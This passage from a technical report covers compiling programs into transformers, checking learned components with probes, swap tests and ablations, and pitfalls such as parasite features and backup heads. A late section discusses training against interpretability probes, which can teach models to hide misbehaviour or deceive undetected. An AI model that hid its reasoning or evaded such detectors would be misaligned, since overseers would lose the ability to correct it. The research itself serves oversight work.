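Lindner and colleagues compressed a compiled program that sorts tokens by counting how many are smaller than each one, then moving each token to the corresponding position. The compiled model uses a separate channel for each possible position. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but apparently stored the position as a single number. The average similarity between the two models' layer outputs stayed around 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Because the loss had directly rewarded matching the original layers, Lindner and colleagues concluded that even such restricted training may not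 preserve the program exactly.

### Training on a program's intermediate values

A program can also guide training without supplying all the weights. Weiss and colleagues added a loss term that penalized differences between a network's attention patterns and those of the RASP program. On three of their harder tasks, the networks reached over 99 percent accuracy, and their attention patterns appeared to match the program's.

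*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a new language and compiler. ALTA allows loops because all layers of its compiled transformers share the same weights. It also writes MLP blocks as lists of rules instead of full lookup tables. Checking whether a five-letter string is in a list of 1,000 words would require a table with $26^5$ (about 11.9 million) entries, but only 1,000 rules.

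One ALTA program checks whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. In each layer, the next unfinished position takes the result from its left neighbor and flips it if its own value is 1. For the input 1, 0, 1, the running results are 1, 1, 0, so the number of ones is even.

In what Shaw and colleagues call trace supervision, the program runs on every training input and records all of its variables before and after each block. In their experiments, they trained only the MLP weights to reproduce these values and compiled the rest. They compared three programs for the odd-or-even task, training on sequences of up to 20 digits and testing on 21 to 40:

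| Program | Result on longer sequences |
|---|---|
| Pass the result along, finding the left neighbor by its position number | Fails |
| Pass the result along, finding the neighbor as "one to the left" | Correct |
| Count all the ones at once, then look up whether the total is odd | Correct only with up to 20 ones |

All three programs are correct when fully compiled. The differences arise because the training data doesn't require every rule. For example, the third program has a rule for a total of 25, but no training sequence contains 25 ones, so the network doesn't need that rule to fit the data. Shaw and colleagues call a program minimal for a dataset if removing any rule, or any condition in a rule, would change its result on that data. They could predict how each trained network would generalize by deleting the unnecessary parts of its program and testing what was left.

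Networks trained only on final answers behaved like the third program, even though the second generalizes better and has fewer rules (7 versus 31, counting only rules needed for the training data). Shaw and colleagues also compiled a program that solves every example in SCAN, a test of turning commands such as "jump twice" into actions. The program needs up to 512 layers, but Transformers trained in the usual way generalized poorly even with 256 encoder and 256 decoder layers.

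### Networks that convert back into code

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, train a transformer first and then convert it into Python, the reverse of compiling a program into weights. Constraints during training guarantee that the conversion is possible. Each variable has its own channels, and each component writes one new variable. The main type of attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value, and attends to a single token. Each MLP block is a lookup table.

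Gradient descent can't adjust an all-or-nothing choice, such as which variable a head reads. Training therefore begins with mixtures of the options and gradually sharpens them until one option dominates. The conversion then keeps only the most likely option for each choice.

On short inputs, the programs scored above 99 percent on five of seven algorithmic tasks. In the hardest setting, with longer inputs and more symbols, they scored more than 50 percentage points below ordinary transformers. The programs did slightly better than an ordinary transformer at finding names in news articles.

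The constraints make a component readable but don't determine which subtask it carries out. One sorting program ran to about 300 lines and relied on rules of thumb. One of its attention heads attended to a 1 when filling the first places in the list and to a 4 when filling later ones. People had solved the same task with two layers and one head.

The original scores counted individual output tokens, but *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) also counted complete answers. Their program for ranking symbols by frequency got 83 percent of tokens right but only 16 percent of complete answers. For addition, the figures were 75 and 3 percent. Different training data and settings raised the share of addition problems answered completely correctly to 76 percent. Sharpening the choices also reduced accuracy. Partway through one run, the network with mixtures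 solved 90.5 percent of additions, but the code extracted at the same point solved 14.2 percent.

Readable code helped Lee and colleagues find a bug. One program counted how often each symbol appeared and passed every sampled test, but it answered "six" when given seven 4s. The code showed that the program had counted correctly. It couldn't answer "seven" because no training example had required that answer. After the researchers added examples with larger counts, five retrained networks were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols.

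The frequency-ranking programs were harder to understand, with over 2,000 lines and 96 components each. Lee and colleagues could explain individual errors but not the whole algorithm. Researchers can also extract code from networks trained without these constraints. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates GPT-2-style transformers into a RASP dialect. The direct translation grows exponentially with the number of layers, but a second step searches for a small part that is sufficient. The result is often a short, readable program.

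### Teaching GPT-2 to imitate a compiled model

None of these methods puts a chosen program into a language model that already exists. Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, did this with GPT-2-large. They compiled a RASP program with Tracr and trained GPT-2 to carry the same internal values. The training used three losses with equal weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{ALG}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ALG}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\Big(1 - \cos\big(M h_i,\, c_i\big)\Big)$$

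The first loss trains GPT-2 to give correct answers. In the second, $h_i$ is GPT-2's residual stream after layer $i$, $c_i$ is the compiled model's, $k$ is the number of layers in the compiled model, and $M$ is a learned matrix that translates $h_i$ into the compiled model's space. This loss is zero when the translated states point in the same direction as the compiled ones. The third loss keeps GPT-2's predictions on ordinary web text close to what they were before this training.

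GPT-2 could still carry the program's values without using them. To prevent this, after layer $k$, Vergara-Browne and Soto kept only the part of the stream that $M$ reads and replaced the rest with the same part of another example's stream. The model could then get the answer reliably only from the injected values. This is similar to the strict version of swap training.

They injected three programs, for matching brackets, adding integers and counting "x"s, and compared the results with fine-tuning that used only the first and third losses.

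| Task | Test inputs | Tracr-Injection | Plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | Like the training data | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Brackets | Almost balanced | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Brackets | Three times as long | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Brackets | With an extra type of bracket | 99.1% | 84.3% |
| Addition | Like the training data | 95.0% | 99.7% |
| Addition | Carries that set off further carries | 47.8% | 49.1% |
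| Addition | Four-digit numbers | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| Counting | Like the training data | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Counting | Only "x"s | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Counting | Three times as long | 2.8% | 3.5% |

Injection clearly improved bracket matching on unfamiliar inputs but did not help with addition, where it also lowered accuracy on familiar inputs. The compiled programs themselves could not solve some of the unfamiliar tests, so not every failure means GPT-2 failed to learn the program. Each result comes from a single run.

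Adding noise to the injected values hurt performance much more than adding it in random directions, so the model uses those values. But the second loss only requires the right values on training inputs. GPT-2 can produce the running total of a sum it saw in training by a method other than the program's, and that method may fail on longer numbers. Vergara-Browne and Soto suggest that future work also train the model to follow the program's causal structure, as interchange intervention training does. The effect on ordinary text was small. GPT-2's perplexity on a collection of Shakespeare rose by less than half a percent, even for addition.

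### Adding exact arithmetic without training

In *A CPU Inside an LLM* (November 2026), Sah calculated weights for an arithmetic circuit and inserted them, without any training, into two existing language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. Both models have 2,560 channels in the residual stream. The circuit adds its own channels, 1,140 in Granite and 2,555 in Qwen, so it doesn't share space with the features the models have learned. It recognizes a calculation in the text, works out the result and raises the scores of the tokens that spell it. The original model then continues writing.

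The rescaling that Tracr leaves out was a major obstacle. These models rescale the stream before each block, by a factor that depends on everything else in it and can vary more than 250-fold. A circuit that reads a small number therefore can't tell whether the number is really small. Sah's circuits also carry a reference value $r$ alongside the number $x$. Rescaling multiplies both by the same factor $\lambda$, which cancels out:

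$$\frac{\lambda x}{\lambda r} = \frac{x}{r}$$

An MLP block has no operation for division, so the circuit approximates this ratio by adding up the outputs of units that respond at many scales. When Sah used a single scale instead, accuracy fell to 8 percent in Granite and 20 percent in Qwen.

The additional channels also affect the original ones, because the rescaling depends on the average squared activation across all channels. If the new channels are nearly silent, they lower this average and make the original activations come out too large. Sah corrects this by multiplying them by

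$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{d+K}} = \sqrt{\frac{2{,}560}{2{,}560 + 1{,}140}} \approx 0.83$$

where $d$ is the number of original channels and $K$ the number of new ones. Without the correction, Granite's score on a test of science questions dropped from 77 to 58 percent.

The main test had 1,200 problems with numbers of up to six digits.

| | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, original model | 15.7% | 47.3% |
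| Correct answers, with the circuit | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| Nonzero weights added | 1.33 million | 2.39 million |
| Memory | 6.8 to 7.9 GiB | 7.9 to 10.7 GiB |
| Time to read 2,048 tokens | 96 to 130 ms | 291 to 434 ms |

The last two rows compare the original model with the modified one, assuming the circuit is stored separately as a sparse add-on. Storing the widened weight matrices in full would roughly double the size of both Granite and Qwen. In a separate comparison, fine-tuning small adapters on 12,800 examples gave 42 percent accuracy for Granite and 62 percent for Qwen, compared with 97 and almost 100 percent for the circuits.

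The circuit handles addition, subtraction and multiplication of whole numbers up to 999,999, provided the product isn't too long. It doesn't handle division, decimals or chains of several operations. Neither this circuit nor a similar one for logic activated on any of 11,134 inputs outside their scope. When Sah zeroed the arithmetic circuit, accuracy returned to about the original model's level. The circuit is therefore responsible for the improvement, but other parts of the model can still do arithmetic, less reliably.

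Even a correct circuit has to write its result in a form that the rest of the model can use. Granite normally writes numbers in chunks of up to three digits. An early version of the circuit wrote one digit at a time, and Granite's score on 60 math word problems fell from 68 to 37 percent. The circuit had calculated correctly in 18 of the 19 problems that Granite newly got wrong, but Granite misread the digits when it continued. Changing the circuit to write the usual chunks fixed this.

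### Whether compiled structure survives further training

Sah does not train the calculated weights. A developer might instead want to compile a component and then train the whole network around it, but there is little direct evidence on whether the component would keep its function. The closest experiment is probably the compression by Lindner and colleagues, who trained only one matrix and still found that the sorting model changed how it stored a variable.

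In a theoretical analysis, Shaw and colleagues consider a loss that penalizes large weights and any departure from the program's intermediate values. If the program is minimal for the training data, slightly changing any one of the compiled MLP weights increases this loss. If the program isn't minimal, this no longer holds, and some weights can change without affecting any prediction on the training data. The rule for 25 ones could therefore disappear while every training answer stayed correct.

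The result covers only MLP weights, changed one at a time, and a loss that already rewards following the program. Ordinary training on final answers has no such reward. As the first section described, very different internal arrangements can give the same outputs, so a network could drift from the compiled arrangement without its loss rising. Freezing the compiled weights would preserve what the component computes from a given input, but the layers before it could still change that input, and the layers after it could stop using its output.

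### Only what someone can program

Weiss and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a strong language model or translation system in RASP, because nobody can write one in any programming language. A more powerful language wouldn't help, because nobody knows the algorithm to write in it. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) compiles a language called PSL into a modified transformer and shows that PSL can express any computation a computer can carry out. The paper also notes that decades of attempts to reduce natural language to rules have failed to cover how people actually use it.

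A task that has one known algorithm often has several. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count to find duplicates. The programs compute different intermediate values, so a designer who wants to inspect a particular value has to choose a program that computes it.

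The program also needs its inputs in a form it can use. In the digit network from the first section, a compiler could supply the adding layers, but the part that reads handwriting would still have to learn from examples. Sah's circuit receives its digits as tokens, but in a word problem the language model must work out which numbers to combine. On GSM8K, a set of word problems, the circuit raised Granite's score from 73.2 to 74.2 percent and Qwen's from 75.6 to 76.4 percent.

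## How to check that a part does its assigned job

A compiled component does its assigned job by construction, at least until someone trains it further. If a component has to learn its job, the designer needs to test whether it did. The designer can use a probe to read a value from the component, intervene on the component to see how the output changes, or intervene on the rest of the network. These tests match the three grades of success in the first section, but a network can pass any of them even if the component doesn't do its assigned job.

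### Reading a value with a probe

Probes can recover information that the network never needed. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision. The researchers then trained probes to recover the tense of other sentences from the network's activations. They did the same for whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural. The table gives the probes' accuracy for one network design, where guessing would score 50 percent.

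| Property | Ready-made word vectors, property varied | Ready-made word vectors, property constant | From scratch, property varied | From scratch, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

The probes did about equally well whether or not the property could have helped the network do its task. Much of the information about the property came from the word vectors, lists of numbers that another model had already learned for each word. But some was there even when the network learned its own vectors.

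In a simpler test, a network had to tell whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a "c" into random strings, which didn't affect the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

A probe can also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word a random label, so that "cat", for example, always had the same meaningless label. A probe can learn such labels only by memorizing them. Its selectivity is

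$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

If a probe identifies parts of speech with 95 percent accuracy but learns the random labels with 85 percent accuracy, its selectivity is the difference, only 10 points. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that this measure favors probes that are bad at memorizing, and that a more complex and accurate probe is less likely to mislead. But this dispute is about what a network encodes, and even a perfectly selective probe can't show that the network uses the information.

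The right control for a probe depends on the shortcut the probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict from a model's internal state whether the model would reach the right answer. A probe could do this partly from how far along the chain of reasoning the state was. As a control, the study trained other probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which left position as the only useful clue. The probes trained on the real labels did clearly better.

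Another safeguard is to test the probe on a different kind of input from its training examples. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes that seemed to detect whether a language model represents a statement as true. They did poorly on negated statements, so they had probably learned something that only correlated with truth in the training examples.

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a more direct approach that Elazar and colleagues took in 2021. They removed the directions that encode a property and measured how the network's behavior changed, using the removal of the same number of random directions as a control. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much that property mattered to the task.

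### Swaps that create their own connection

When researchers apply swap tests to a finished network, they usually don't know which component to swap, so they search for one by training an alignment map, a reversible function that translates the activations into new coordinates. They then swap one coordinate and translate the result back.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show how the map can create a connection that the network doesn't use. Suppose that a language model has a number $g$ that is −1 if a sentence is about a man and +1 if it is about a woman, but never uses it. Another number, $n$, makes the next verb plural if it is above zero. All the sentences have singular subjects, so $n$ is always −1. Now consider the map

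$$z_1 = g, \qquad z_2 = n - 1.5g$$

which translates back as $g = z_1$ and $n = z_2 + 1.5z_1$. A sentence about a man has the coordinates $(-1, 0.5)$. If researchers replace $z_1$ with its value from a sentence about a woman, the coordinates become $(1, 0.5)$. This translates back to $n = 2$, so the verb becomes plural. A swap in the other direction gives $n = -4$, which keeps it singular. These swaps suggest that the model makes verbs plural after women, but only the map connects gender to the verb.

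Sutter and colleagues proved that such a linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. They proved a similar result for rotations, under stricter conditions. They also found a map that produced this false grammar rule in Pythia-1b, a language model with about a billion parameters.

A more realistic case involved addition in Llama 3.1 8B. When the model adds 27 and 64, it might store whether to carry a one from the last digits. If so, replacing that stored value with "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. A rotation could not produce this effect reliably, but a slightly more flexible linear map could. Although the two directions that this map used could control the model's answer, its addition barely depended on them. When Sutter and colleagues removed them, accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1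 to 98.8 percent, while removing two random directions left it at about 99.1 percent.

### Backup components

A small drop in performance after an ablation doesn't prove that the component did nothing, because other parts may have taken over its job. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports an example in GPT-2 small, which correctly continues "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads did most of the name copying. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all three with averages, the right name's lead over the wrong one, measured in logits, fell by only 5 percent, because other heads had begun to copy the name. The researchers called the eight most influential of these backup name movers.

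Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. But McGrath and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much the rest of a model compensates on ordinary text when they replace a single attention head's output with its output for unrelated text. They compared the head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the drop in that logit after the replacement. If the head contributes 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for 0.3. The amount varied greatly between heads and between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

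Some of this compensation, possibly 30 percent, came from the rescaling step before the output. This step divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that grows with the stream's size. If removing a head makes the stream smaller, $S$ falls to $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more. The change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D$$

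where $\Delta D$ is the change in the head's direct contribution. With a logit of 10, a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02 and a $\Delta D$ of −0.5, the logit falls by only 0.31. The rescaling has made up for 0.19 without any other head taking over.

A network with a backup copy of the left digit can also pass the swap tests. Suppose the later layers of the digit network use the left-digit units whenever any of them is active, but switch to a copy of the digit in the unassigned units when all the left-digit units are silent. Every swap of the left-digit units then gives the right sum. Changing the unassigned units, as strict interchange intervention training does, has no effect because the network isn't using the copy. The copy affects the output only when the left-digit units are silent, so the designer also has to test the rest of the network with those units silenced.

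Wang and colleagues used a similar test to check whether their list of components was complete. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit they had found, and $F$ the average lead of the right name. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the difference

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

should be small, where $\setminus K$ means that $K$ has been switched off. A backup outside the circuit makes the difference large, because the full model keeps working while the circuit fails. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only some of them. Their circuit passed for random subsets and for groups of heads with the same role. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found a difference of up to 3.09, which is 87 percent of the full model's normal lead.

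Setting a component's output to zero can also make the component look more solely responsible for its subtask than it is, because later layers may rely on it for a constant, as in the earlier example of $3x + 2$. Replacing the output with its average avoids this. Relearning tests check whether a little training brings the ability back.

### When almost any network matches any algorithm

Alignment maps don't have to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that without limits on the map, any network can match any algorithm for its task under five assumptions:

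1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as texts and digital images can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so each layer preserves all the information about the input.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some set of activations that produces it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
5. The network solves the task.

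An unrestricted map can do the computation itself. Suppose a swap combines a left digit of 7 with a right digit of 5. When the map translates these values back into activations, it can produce ones already associated with the output 12. The swap then gives the right answer even if the network never represented the two digits separately.

The paper tested this on a small network that compared two pairs of items and had to determine whether both pairs matched or both differed. With a flexible map, more than 80 percent of swaps succeeded even before the network had been trained. Another experiment used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a task like the one with Mary and John. The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded the order of the names. Flexible maps made every swap succeed in untrained models of all sizes. They also aligned the algorithm, though less accurately,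 with the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which can't do the task. These experiments go beyond the theorem because they don't meet its last assumption.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. The match under a linear map followed the model's accuracy more closely, but was sometimes higher.

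The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but does not guarantee that researchers can find it from a limited number of examples. The flexible maps failed when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences, though they generalized to new examples in the other experiments. Testing on new inputs is therefore important.

Linear maps may miss information that a network uses, while unrestricted maps can find an algorithm in almost any network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, but reports no known example of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. Restricting the map to linear functions may therefore be reasonable for language models, but the false grammar rule shows that this restriction isn't enough.

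### Components chosen before training

The theorem is much less of a problem when the designer chooses the component before training. To test the left-digit units, the designer copies their activations directly from one run to another, without searching for a map. If the swap gives the right sum, the network's own later layers must have produced it. In the experiments above, alignments that used the original units without transforming them usually did worst, even though the researchers could still search for the best units.

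Swap training puts the flexibility in the weights, all of which it can adjust until the swaps succeed. This is why Geiger and colleagues' digit network could pass almost every training swap but fail most test swaps. Still, researchers remove a map after the analysis, whereas the trained weights are part of the network that people will use. If the swaps also work on new inputs, they show something about how that network responds to changes in the component, but not whether the network has a backup for that component.

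Tracr-Injection and OpenAI's bridges reintroduce the search, because both learn to translate between two models' activations. A learned translation could connect unrelated directions, so a match between the translated values is not enough evidence without a further check, such as Vergara-Browne and Soto's noise test.

### Can a test also be a training target?

Many methods in this report train a network directly on a measure of its internals, such as concept accuracy or successful swaps. Some AI safety researchers consider this dangerous when the measure is meant to detect bad behavior. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 warning: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Training against a detector can thus produce the harder-to-detect misbehavior described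 in the first section. Zvi Mowshowitz calls such training "the most forbidden technique" because developers lose the detector when they most need it.

Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found in *How RL Design Determines Whether a Correctness Probe Is Safe* that an accurate probe made a bad reward. They trained a model with half a billion parameters to solve arithmetic puzzles. A probe on its activations ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one 98.2 percent of the time, but the model's performance collapsed when they added the probe's score to the reward. The result also held for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

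In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026), the interpretability company Goodfire argues that some forms of training on internals can avoid this, and describes an approach called intentional design. Suppose a model trains on mathematics written in pirate speech. Interpretability tools split the gradient into labeled parts, so developers could choose to teach the mathematics without the pirate style. Deleting the pirate-style parts from the gradient fails, because training on the data still rewards that style, so the model learns another way to represent it. Goodfire therefore looks for methods that don't "fight" backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradients.

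Its first demonstration aimed to reduce hallucinations, or invented facts. A probe scored the model's answers, and these scores were used as a reward. The probe read the activations of a frozen copy of the model, so training could change the scores only by changing the text of the answers. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* explains that this was meant to make it easier for the model to stop hallucinating than to evade the probe. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* reports that hallucinations fell without unwanted side effects. The probe still detected hallucinations in the trained model after billions of tokens of reinforcement learning.

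Other results suggest that the training method affects whether probes keep working. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained language models with about a billion parameters against probes for toxic language. The probes kept working when the models learned from preferences between pairs of answers, but worked less well when the models learned by imitating examples. In both cases, newly trained probes detected toxicity accurately, so the information was still in the models.

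*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that these are questions for experiments. Its author points out that developers already train on imperfect measures of behavior, and sees no reason to assume that measures of internals are worse. A measure can be useful if the intended behavior is easier to learn than a way around the measure. The author worries more about retraining the probe repeatedly during training, which may teach the model to hide information from any probe of that kind. If the probe stays fixed, researchers may still be able to train a new one that works afterwards.

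A commenter on the essay replied that developers need at least one detector that training has never influenced. If they train on a model's internals and the detector stops finding the bad behavior, the behavior may only have changed into a form the detector misses. The commenter also expects AI companies to use this kind of training if it seems to work, without first showing that other detectors remain reliable.

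Byrnes accepts the warning for straightforward training of language models, but argues that a different design might work. The human brain appears to contain an example. Believing that a distant friend is happy can feel rewarding, so the brain's reward system must respond to beliefs as well as to sights and sounds. This reward changes what people want. Beliefs change mainly through learning to predict the world, so the reward doesn't directly train the brain to form false beliefs that trigger it.

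Byrnes later added that this separation isn't complete. If a system happens to find a form of deception that doesn't trigger the detector, the reward can still teach it to repeat that behavior. One reply suggested using gradient routing so that interpretability-based rewards update only the parameters responsible for desires. Nobody knows whether a language model has such parameters, or whether designers could create them without making the model much less capable.

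So far the experiments support a limited version of Goodfire's position. Much depends on whether the rest of the training still rewards what the measure penalizes, as the label loss can reward leakage in a jointly trained concept bottleneck. The experiments cover hallucinations, toxic language and arithmetic, but not models that deceive their developers. Deception would be a harder test because a successful lie may not be visible in the output either.

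### Planning the tests in advance

Before training, a designer should decide which tests training will not use. If the digit network trains on swaps, for example, the reserved tests could include ablating the left-digit units and then probing the unassigned units for the left digit. Even reserved tests lose value if the designer keeps changing the training setup until the network passes them. Goodfire suggests using quick interpretability tools during training and slower, more thorough ones afterwards. It cautions that tools based on the same assumptions about how networks store information may share blind spots.

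At least some tests should use inputs unlike those in training. For the digit network, these could be unfamiliar handwriting and pairs of digits that never appeared together. The designer should choose changes that would expose a likely shortcut, as negation did for the truth probes.

Later fine-tuning can change what a component does, so the designer should repeat the tests after each major stage of training. It helps to run both the original probe and a newly trained one. If only the new probe works, the information is still there in a different form, and any monitor that relies on the old form needs replacing. If both fail, the information may be gone or in a form that neither probe can read.

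The results should also include a measure of exclusivity. One option is the share of the component's possible contribution that disappears when it is switched off:

$$E = \frac{A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{ablated}}}{A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, and "without" refers to a network that never had access to the relevant information. In the first section's example, the digit network got 60 percent of sums right after its left-digit units were ablated, whereas a network that knows only the right digit can get 10 percent right. If the intact network gets 98 percent right, then $E = 38/88 \approx 43$ percent, so more than half of the benefit of knowing the left digit doesn't depend on those units. The designer should also report how much the ablation harms unrelated tasks, such as naming the color of the ink, because $E$ doesn't measure whether the component has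 other jobs.
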